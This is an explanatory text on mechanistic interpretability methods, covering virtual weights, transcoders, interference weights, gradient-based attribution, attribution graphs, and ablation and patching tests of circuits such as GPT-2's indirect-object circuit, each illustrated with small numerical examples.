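The virtual weights introduced earlier describe how one part of a transformer affects another through the residual stream. Suppose the stream has three numbers per token. For each unit of activation, an earlier neuron adds (1, 0, 2) to the stream, and a later neuron reads the stream with weights (0.5, 3, −1). The virtual weight between them is

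1 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5

so the earlier neuron inhibits the later one. This covers only the direct connection. The earlier neuron may also affect the later one through attention heads and MLPs in the layers between.

If the units are features spread over many neurons, the link between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it passes through the nonlinear function of every neuron involved, and no single number describes it for all inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder is a wider ReLU layer that they train to reproduce the MLP's output while keeping few of its units active. Each unit is a feature with two lists of numbers, an encoder that reads from the stream and a decoder that adds to it. For two features at the same token, the direct contribution of the earlier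 one to the later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (decoder of the earlier feature · encoder of the later feature)

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add calculation as above. Only the activation depends on the input. The other factor is a fixed weight between two features, which researchers can compute without running the model. For a route through an attention head, the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to the earlier token.

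Dunefsky and colleagues explain the advantage with a hypothetical feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature activates a later feature. It wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to activate it. Fixed weights can help answer both questions because they describe the connection in general.

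The same approach can suggest what a feature means. Multiplying a feature's encoder by the encoding of every token in the vocabulary gives each token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that it generally responds to Polish surnames. That is plausible, but "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, so the label may be too narrow.

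These weights belong to the transcoder, which approximates the original MLP, so a circuit read from them explains the original model only as far as the approximation holds.

### Interference weights

In the earlier example of superposition, with three features stored in two neurons, the virtual weight from each feature to its own readout is 1, and the virtual weight to each of the other two readouts is −0.5. The negative weights serve no purpose in the network and exist only because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but read literally, they mean that each feature inhibits the other two. With five evenly spaced directions, some of the unwanted weights are positive (about 0.31), and a researcher could mistake them for excitation.

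*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such weights in small artificial networks and presents its results as preliminary. In one experiment, the team stored 100 features in 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated artificial network, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not fully separate them. The team had also seen signs of this overlap in a real language model.

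Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found specific examples of interference weights in a trained transformer. They studied a one-layer model with about 2.9 million parameters, using a transcoder for its MLP. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

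Turner and colleagues used two measurements to separate such weights from useful ones. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's loss, a measure of prediction error. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

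The largest weights are sometimes a good guide to how a feature works. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they favoured pieces of Chinese characters. They were misleading for a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, which suggests that it tracks where in the text a token appears. But position also reached the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two influences added up to a nearly constant number. The largest weights could not have revealed what the feature actually depended on, which was a signal from attention that was similar for line breaks and other blank space, together with negative weights that kept the feature off for other blank space.

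Removing the least effective weights helps only to a point. Writing out every virtual weight expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million. Turner and colleagues found that discarding 70% of these raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from about 3.33 at the end of training. Discarding 85% added just under 0.1 nats and still left about 50 million weights, for a model with a single layer. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remedy is a better choice of features, since a model that needs many weights in one set of units may need far fewer in another. Other researchers train models whose weights are mostly zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), or split the parameters into components.

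Virtual weights also make the editing test harder to apply. Each one is a product of numbers it shares with many others, so generally no edit to the original parameters changes only one virtual weight. In the example with three features, six parameters determine nine virtual weights. Turner and colleagues had to remove weights from the expanded version of the model, which includes the transcoder's errors.

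Whether an explanation should leave out interference weights is also debatable. They are real connections, and on the interventionist account the "utions" weight describes a causal influence. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think AI alignment researchers can probably ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced. Leaving them out seems reasonable when describing what the model has learned. It is riskier when predicting how the model will behave on unusual inputs, where features that rarely occur together may do so. The same researchers say their team turned to attribution graphs, which trace influences on a single prompt, largely to avoid interference weights.

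## How is the contribution of a path measured on a particular input?

When a weight connects two neurons directly, the earlier neuron's contribution to the later one is the weight multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation. When A = 2, B adds 1.5 × 4 = 6 to D and C adds 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 10. Each product is an attribution, an estimate of how much one unit contributed to another on a given input. Including the activation removes two of the difficulties with raw weights, because an inactive neuron gets an attribution of zero and rescaling a neuron makes no difference.

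A longer path passes through nonlinear functions, so A's contribution to D through C is harder to calculate. The calculation also requires a baseline, an alternative input for comparison. With A = 0 as the baseline, B, C and D all start at zero, so the contributions are again 6 through B and 4 through C. A large model has too many paths to change each one separately, so researchers estimate the contributions from gradients.

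### Gradient times activation

The gradient of D with respect to A is the rate at which D changes when A changes very slightly. A backward pass computes this gradient by starting at the output and multiplying slopes layer by layer. A single pass gives the gradient for every neuron, and multiplying each gradient by the neuron's activation gives that neuron's attribution.

At A = 2, the slope along the path through C is 3 × 2 = 6, so gradient times activation gives 6 × 2 = 12, but the path's real contribution is 4. The path through B gets 3 × 2 = 6, which is correct, so the two attributions add up to 18 when D is 10. The method treats the slope at A = 2 as constant down to A = 0, but C stays at zero until A reaches 4/3.

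### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and others published in 2017, uses the average slope between the baseline and the input:

attribution = (input − baseline) × (average gradient between baseline and input)

As A goes from 0 to 2, the slope along the path through C is 0 for the first two thirds and 6 for the last third. The average slope is 2, and multiplying it by the change in A, which is also 2, gives an attribution of 4. The slope through B is 3 throughout, so its attribution is 6, and the two attributions add up to 10. Attributions always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of a circuit.

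In practice, researchers estimate the average from a few points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.2 to 2, four lie above 4/3, and the estimate for the path through C is 4.8 instead of 4. The contributions also depend on the baseline. With A = 1 as the baseline, the path through C still contributes 4, but the path through B contributes only 3.

The original method covers only a network's inputs. Arora and colleagues describe three ways researchers have extended it to neurons inside the network. The three can give different results, as they do for the altered network from earlier, where D = ReLU(1.5B + 2C − 8). In that network, D is 0 when A = 0 and 2 when A = 2.

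| Method | Attribution to B | Attribution to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| IG-inputs | 2/3 | 4/9 | 10/9 |
| IG-activations | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Conductance moves A from 0 to 2 and adds up the changes in D that pass through each neuron along the way. IG-inputs also moves A, but multiplies each neuron's total change by the average slope from that neuron to D. IG-activations leaves A at 2 and moves one neuron at a time from its baseline value to its actual value.

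Of the three, only conductance gives values that add up to the change in D, and Arora and colleagues consider it arguably the most principled. But its values don't predict the effect of ablating a single neuron. Setting either B or C alone to zero lowers D by 2, which is the value IG-activations gives for each.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear function as if it multiplied its input by a constant. Llama 3.1, for example, uses a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. When x = 1, the factor and the output are both about 0.73. The gradient is about 0.93, because the factor rises with x, so gradient times input is larger than the output. RelP freezes the factor at 0.73, so the attribution equals the output. It also freezes attention patterns and the rescaling step in layer normalisation.

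Neurons in Llama also multiply two quantities. If these are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but gradient times input attributes 6 to each, for a total of 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication. With these changes, the attributions in each layer add up to the model's output. The changes affect only the backward pass, so the model's activations and answers stay the same.

RelP doesn't correct the error in the four-neuron network. C's ReLU has a slope of 1 when A = 2, with or without freezing, so RelP also gives 12 for the path through C. The missing −8 comes from the constant −4 in C, multiplied by the weight of 2 from C to D. The equations that Arora and colleagues give for Llama's layers contain no such constants, so the problem doesn't arise there. However, attributions that sum to the right total may still misstate causal effects, because changing an input in the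 real model also changes the factors that RelP holds fixed, and RelP leaves out the effect of those changes.

### Testing attributions on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence templates, they averaged attributions over 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the units with the highest attributions as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs by replacing activations with averages, either outside the circuit or inside it. They ran these tests on the original model, without any frozen parts.

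Using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs already made circuits a hundred times smaller with integrated gradients (the IG-activations version). These circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's activations with a small number of active features. Switching to RelP closed this gap and produced the circuits of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, using one backward pass instead of ten.

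Arora and colleagues also found that attributions to activations varied more widely than attributions to outputs and had more extreme values, so fewer units accounted for the same total. Activations again gave much smaller circuits than outputs in two Gemma 2 models. RelP's advantage also held for single sentences without a matching counterpart, with zero as the baseline.

There is good evidence that RelP finds neurons that matter for this task, but the task is narrow. The templates are simple, and the score depends only on the model's preference between two forms of one verb. Only MLP neurons were candidates, and the attention heads ran as usual, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

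RelP's advantage may also be specific to small units. On a benchmark whose circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08 over five tasks. Choosing components at random gave 0.74.

A circuit in the sense of a graph needs edges as well as neurons, so Arora and colleagues also scored connections between neurons. They started with the 1,000 neurons that had the highest attributions and compared two versions of RelP. One measured the total effect of an earlier neuron on a later one by letting the gradient pass through other MLPs between them. The other measured only the direct effect by blocking those routes. Keeping the strongest direct connections worked best, and preserved over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 edges. Even with at most 1,000 neurons, a diagram with that many edges is too large for a person to read.

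Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use RelP more cautiously, as a "hypothesis generator", in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They ranked neurons by RelP in models from the Pythia family, then intervened on the top-ranked neurons to find out how many it took to control agreement. In the one-billion-parameter model, they eventually reduced the main channel for agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. This order seems right, since RelP is fast enough to rank every neuron and interventions can then test the few ranked highest.

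### Steering the answer to a two-step question

The agreement tests show that a set of neurons matters, but not what each one does. Arora and colleagues studied the roles of individual neurons with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had already studied this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

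In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP picked out 257 neurons on the Dallas question. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen number. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

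The researchers also steered a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset, with multipliers from 0 to 2. In most cases, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This is stronger evidence than the Dallas example, because the neuron had the same effect on many questions that nobody had used to choose it by hand.

For the six groups, the researchers selected the neurons by hand and chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, which makes a good match easier to find. They also observed only the model's answers, so confirming the step from Texas to Austin would require suppressing the "Texas" neurons and checking that the "say Austin" neurons become less active.

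### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows all the larger contributions on one prompt in a single diagram. For the four-neuron network at A = 2, the edges from A to B and C would be 4 and 6, and the edges from B and C to D would be 6 and 4. At A = 1, C would be missing because it is inactive.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for language models, using a method close to that of Dunefsky and colleagues. The nodes are features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and, unlike a feature in an ordinary transcoder, can add to the MLP outputs at all later layers as well as at its own. When several layers repeat or amplify the same signal, one feature can represent it across all of them, which shortens the paths in the graph.

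Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which on its own is a rather rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, because it used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a more exact copy for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values recorded. They also add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version as a fixed error term. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. As with ordinary transcoders, the edge between two features is the earlier one's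 activation multiplied by a weight. The weight sums the effects of all routes between them that run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the nonlinear function. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Their usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

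Error terms guarantee the right output without explaining it. They affect later features, but nothing in the graph produces them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

Researchers disagree about whether the features are worth training. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison used only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. A fairer test would apply the same gradient-based tracing to all neurons. Their results suggest that the gap would then be much smaller, at least on tasks like agreement.

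### Checking the graphs on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, Ameisen and colleagues changed features' contributions inside it and compared the results with the graph.

One test examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one route for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features along the last-digit route weakened and the others stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the routes were separate but was less reliable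 for predicting the exact result of interfering with them.

A broader test on 20 prompts ablated every feature in each graph. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured in the original model (1 would mean an identical ranking). A third test made the same change in both models and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph deserve less confidence than short ones.

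These experiments are also more lenient than they appear. The researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero had too little effect on the output. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention frozen in the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that this nearly guarantees a direct edge will pass. The real test is whether changing one feature has the predicted effect two or more steps later.

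### Attention and saturated softmaxes

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

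Unfreezing attention and taking gradients through it doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient can miss almost all of an attention score's influence. A head gives each earlier token a score, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.99995, and the softmax is saturated, meaning that a small change in the score hardly affects the weight. Gradient times activation therefore gives the score an attribution of about 0.0005, although lowering the score to 0 would reduce the weight to 0.5.

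Integrated gradients can recover the full difference of 0.5, because the slope is much larger between 0 and 10 than at 10. With only ten points, though, the estimate is about 0.37. RelP and attribution graphs avoid noisy gradients here by treating the attention weights as fixed, so they give no credit to influence that passes through those weights. The model's output probabilities also come from a softmax, but that case is easier because researchers can trace contributions to the logits, the scores that go into the softmax, as both Arora and Ameisen do.

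Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining each attention score separately by attributing it to pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. This is possible in principle because the score depends on the product of the two. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the relevant pattern may be spread over several heads. Until this method is practical, an attribution graph can be accurate and still miss the main step.

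### Features that the model doesn't have

A transcoder learns to match an MLP's output, but it may compute that output differently. Olah (2025) gives a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he describes as very preliminary. The original model returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), as in the earlier example. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these same units. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this input and produces the answer for all three places at once.

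The original model has no such unit and treats the three numbers separately. The transcoder memorised the input because its training penalises active features, and using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using three. An attribution graph for this input would show a single memorised fact where the model performs three independent calculations, though the output would still be correct.

Olah points out that a transcoder can't differ too much from the model's own computation, because it has to match the model after every layer. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it helps less with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can skip layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds on a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in. The ordinary transcoders showed a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another over several layers. The cross-layer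 version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which removed the chain from the graph. If the original model does use such a chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but shows the wrong steps.

One possible remedy is to train transcoders to match the original layer's slopes as well as its outputs. In Olah's example, this removed the memorised feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds slopes that a good explanation should leave out. Researchers can also use neurons instead of learned features, as Arora and colleagues do. Neurons are part of the original model, but freezing the nonlinearities is still an approximation.

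### Contributions and functions

An attribution graph records how much each part of a network contributed on one input. Even when the attributions are exact, they leave out the operations that the network applies to any input, which make up its computational graph. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining an attribution graph does not explain the computational graph.

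The four-neuron network shows the difference. Suppose we replace C = ReLU(3A − 4) with C = ReLU(A) and change nothing else. When A = 2, all four activations are the same as before, and integrated gradients again gives 6 for the path through B and 4 for the path through C. But when A = 1, D is 5 in the new network and 3 in the original. Someone who knew only the contributions at A = 2 couldn't tell that C has a threshold in one network and not in the other.

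Bushnaq and colleagues think this kind of gap causes practical problems. Transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they replace, so it is hard to work out which parameters to edit to change a behaviour, or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers propose splitting up the model's parameters instead of its activations.

Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graphs are valid only locally, and that the goal is a set of units and connections that hold for every input. A natural response is to study many inputs, which works best when researchers can list them all. For addition, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most of the weights between the features made sense. They also used the plots to correct some of their labels. For example, they had thought, based on ordinary text, that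 one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

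## How do ablation and patching test a proposed circuit?

Ablation and patching are the usual tests of a proposed circuit because they change an activation and measure the result, whereas an attribution only estimates what the result would be. The experimenter has to choose what replaces the activation, and this choice affects both the circuit's score and what the score means.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

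Suppose somebody proposes that A → B → D is the circuit and that C doesn't matter. To test this, an experimenter removes the information in C and checks whether D stays the same. Zero ablation sets C to 0. Mean ablation sets C to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation gives C the value it has on another input, usually a random one. If the dataset consists of A = 1 and A = 2, C's average is 1, and D takes these values:

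| A | Unmodified network | C set to zero | C set to its mean | C taken from the other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With mean ablation, D is wrong by 2 on each input, but its average is right because the errors cancel. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that C is irrelevant. Resample ablation makes D wrong by 4 on each input and makes D larger at A = 1 than at A = 2, but the average is again 6.5.

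Zero ablation gives the right result for A = 1 only because C is already inactive there. Zero is a natural "off" value for a ReLU neuron, but most components of a transformer have no such value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled for this reason. If an activation always lies between 9 and 11, the rest of the network may rely on it being about 10, and setting it to zero removes that constant along with the information carried by its variation. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset determines what they test.

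### Patching in both directions

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another (some researchers call this an interchange intervention). Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components process the landmark, because patching those components moves the answer towards "Paris". Copying from the Italian version of the original prompt would instead show where the model represents the language. Patching only tests for what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find the components that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

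Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted". They can copy clean activations into the corrupted run to test which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, or copy corrupted activations into the clean run to test which are necessary to maintain it.

Trying to destroy a behaviour and trying to restore it can point to different neurons. In the altered network from earlier, D = ReLU(1.5B + 2C − 8), changing either B or C alone was enough to lower D from 2 to 0, but not to raise it from 0 to 2. An experimenter would therefore find both neurons by destroying the behaviour, but neither by restoring it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an AND gate. With an OR gate, where either neuron is enough, the results are reversed. Backup components behave like OR gates, so an experimenter who only tries to destroy the behaviour may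 miss them.

Restoring a component can also succeed without revealing the earlier steps it depends on. If we copy the clean value of D into the corrupted run, the output is right even though B and C are still wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Destroying activations instead would also reveal the head and both words.

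To test a whole circuit, researchers patch many components at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish two ways of doing this. If researchers restore the circuit's components in a corrupted run, clean information can also spread through connections outside the circuit. If they instead corrupt every connection outside the circuit in a clean run, the clean signal can pass only through the circuit. The second method therefore tests whether the circuit is sufficient, even though it corrupts information instead of restoring it.

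A successful patch is rather weak evidence by itself. Joshi and colleagues argue that it shows only that changing those components is enough to change the output. Other components might do the same, and the model might not need the patched ones. They treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, so the claim must state what stays fixed. In the AND example, B is necessary at A = 2 if C stays at 2. They recommend testing both sufficiency and necessity as a practical step towards stronger evidence.

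### Path patching

Activation patching changes a component for everything that reads from it. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, lets the changed value travel along chosen connections only. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned it into a general test for any set of paths:

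1. Rewrite the network so that every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. If several paths share a neuron, copy that neuron too.
2. Choose a reference input and a counterfactual input.
3. Give the reference input to the paths that the hypothesis treats as important, and the counterfactual input to all the others.
4. Run the rewritten network and compare its output with the original network's output on the reference input.

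For the four-neuron network, the rewritten version is

D = ReLU(1.5 × ReLU(2A₁) + 2 × ReLU(3A₂ − 4))

where A₁ starts the path through B and A₂ the path through C. With A = 2 as the reference and A = 1 as the counterfactual, this reproduces the path effects from earlier: D falls from 10 to 6 through C alone, to 7 through B alone and to 3 through both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the rewritten network's output is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect, for a deterministic model.

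Now suppose the hypothesis is that only the path through B matters. Then changing A₂ should leave D at 10, but D falls to 6, so 4 of the total effect of 7 is unexplained. Averaged over pairs of inputs, this gives the score

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect) / (average total effect)

which is 1 − 4/7, or 43%. Swapping the two inputs gives the same result. The formula averages the size of each error, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel as they did under mean ablation. A large error on a rare input can still disappear in the average, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum error when rare failures matter.

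They used the method to test an explanation of induction, a form of copying. If "Nathan" appears earlier in a text, a language model that reads "N" again will predict "athan". The simple explanation involves two attention heads. One records, at each token, which token came before it. The other, called an induction head, uses these records to find what followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In a two-layer attention-only transformer, the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Adding paths for more of the information that first-layer heads carry, and for matches of up to three tokens, raised this to 55.2%.

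The researchers then looked at the tokens on which the patched model did worse. One of the induction heads also seemed to promote any earlier token that was likely to repeat, whatever came before it. Adding paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. The simple explanation was right about part of the mechanism, but a purely qualitative test could easily have missed how much the explanation left out.

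The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing each one is often impractical in large models. Researchers commonly patch single connections or groups of paths instead.

### Faithfulness and completeness scores

A faithfulness score puts a circuit's performance on a scale from an entirely ablated network to an intact one. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, averaged over a dataset. In the version that Arora and colleagues use,

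faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(everything else) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

The experimenter keeps the normal activations of the parts named in brackets and ablates the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

In this example, the measure is the average of D over A = 1 and A = 2, and ablation sets neurons to zero, leaving the input A and the output D in place. D averages 6.5 in the full network and 0 when both B and C are ablated. With only C ablated, D is 3 and 6, which average 4.5, so the circuit A → B → D has a faithfulness score of 4.5/6.5, or 0.69. With only B ablated, D is 0 and 4, which average 2, so the circuit's completeness score is 2/6.5, or 0.31.

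With mean ablation, the same measure is undefined, because setting both B and C to their means leaves D at 6.5 on both inputs and makes the denominator zero. A better measure is the difference between D at A = 2 and D at A = 1, which is 7 in the full network. It falls to 3 when we ablate C and to 4 when we ablate B, whether we use zeros or means. The circuit then scores 0.43 for faithfulness and 0.57 for completeness, in line with the result from path patching. The earlier score of 0.69 was higher because it also reflected the general level of D.

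In this network the two scores add up to 1, so the completeness score adds no information. It is more useful when parts of a network duplicate each other. If two neurons can each produce the whole behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them scores 1 on both measures, and the high completeness score means that the circuit is missing something.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56. In 2024, Miller and colleagues described the circuit for this task as the most studied language model circuit.

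The proposed algorithm is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that appear twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence that contains three unrelated names and so has no right answer. For three late heads, this greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, so the researchers called them name mover heads. A check on the heads' weights supported the label. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

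Path patching also showed that four earlier heads steer the name movers' attention away from "John", and that these heads depend on still earlier ones that detect the repeated name. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the heads make the right answer less likely, and eight are backups that take over when the name movers are ablated.

To evaluate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of heads outside it with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information. A head could still signal that the next word should be a name, but not which name the sentence had repeated. Zero ablation had given noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. The MLPs ran as usual, so the circuit doesn't explain their part in the task. Ablating all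 the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

One of the paper's three proposed criteria, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, or 87% of it.

The completeness criterion requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly after we remove the same heads from both, whichever of the circuit's heads we choose. The completeness score above covers only the case in which we remove the whole circuit. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small differences between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst subsets found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore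 missing something important, and the subsets that produced these large differences had no obvious interpretation.

Minimality requires every head to matter in at least some situation. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads such that, after removing that set, removing the head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is quite a low bar because they could choose the most favourable set.

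A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. This is good evidence that faithfulness alone shouldn't decide between two circuits.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should lead to more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the wrong name a third time instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result still supports the claim about repeated names.

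### How scores depend on the method

The 87% figure was measured with one particular procedure. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define such a procedure: the size of the units; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to destroy or restore the signal; and whether to change the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

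They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific token positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Scores also fell when they ablated every token position, and rose when they calculated the means from more sentences.

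The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. With C at zero, the small network keeps 100% of D when A = 1 and 60% when A = 2. These percentages average 80%, but dividing the average of D with C at zero by the original average of D gives 69%. With C at its mean, the two methods give 123% and 100%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Averaging the percentages instead gives the indirect-object circuit a substantially higher score.

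Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with some in the tens of thousands of percent. Extreme values can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so they may be weak evidence about the circuit. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit reproduces the model's average preference much better than the model's behaviour on particular sentences.

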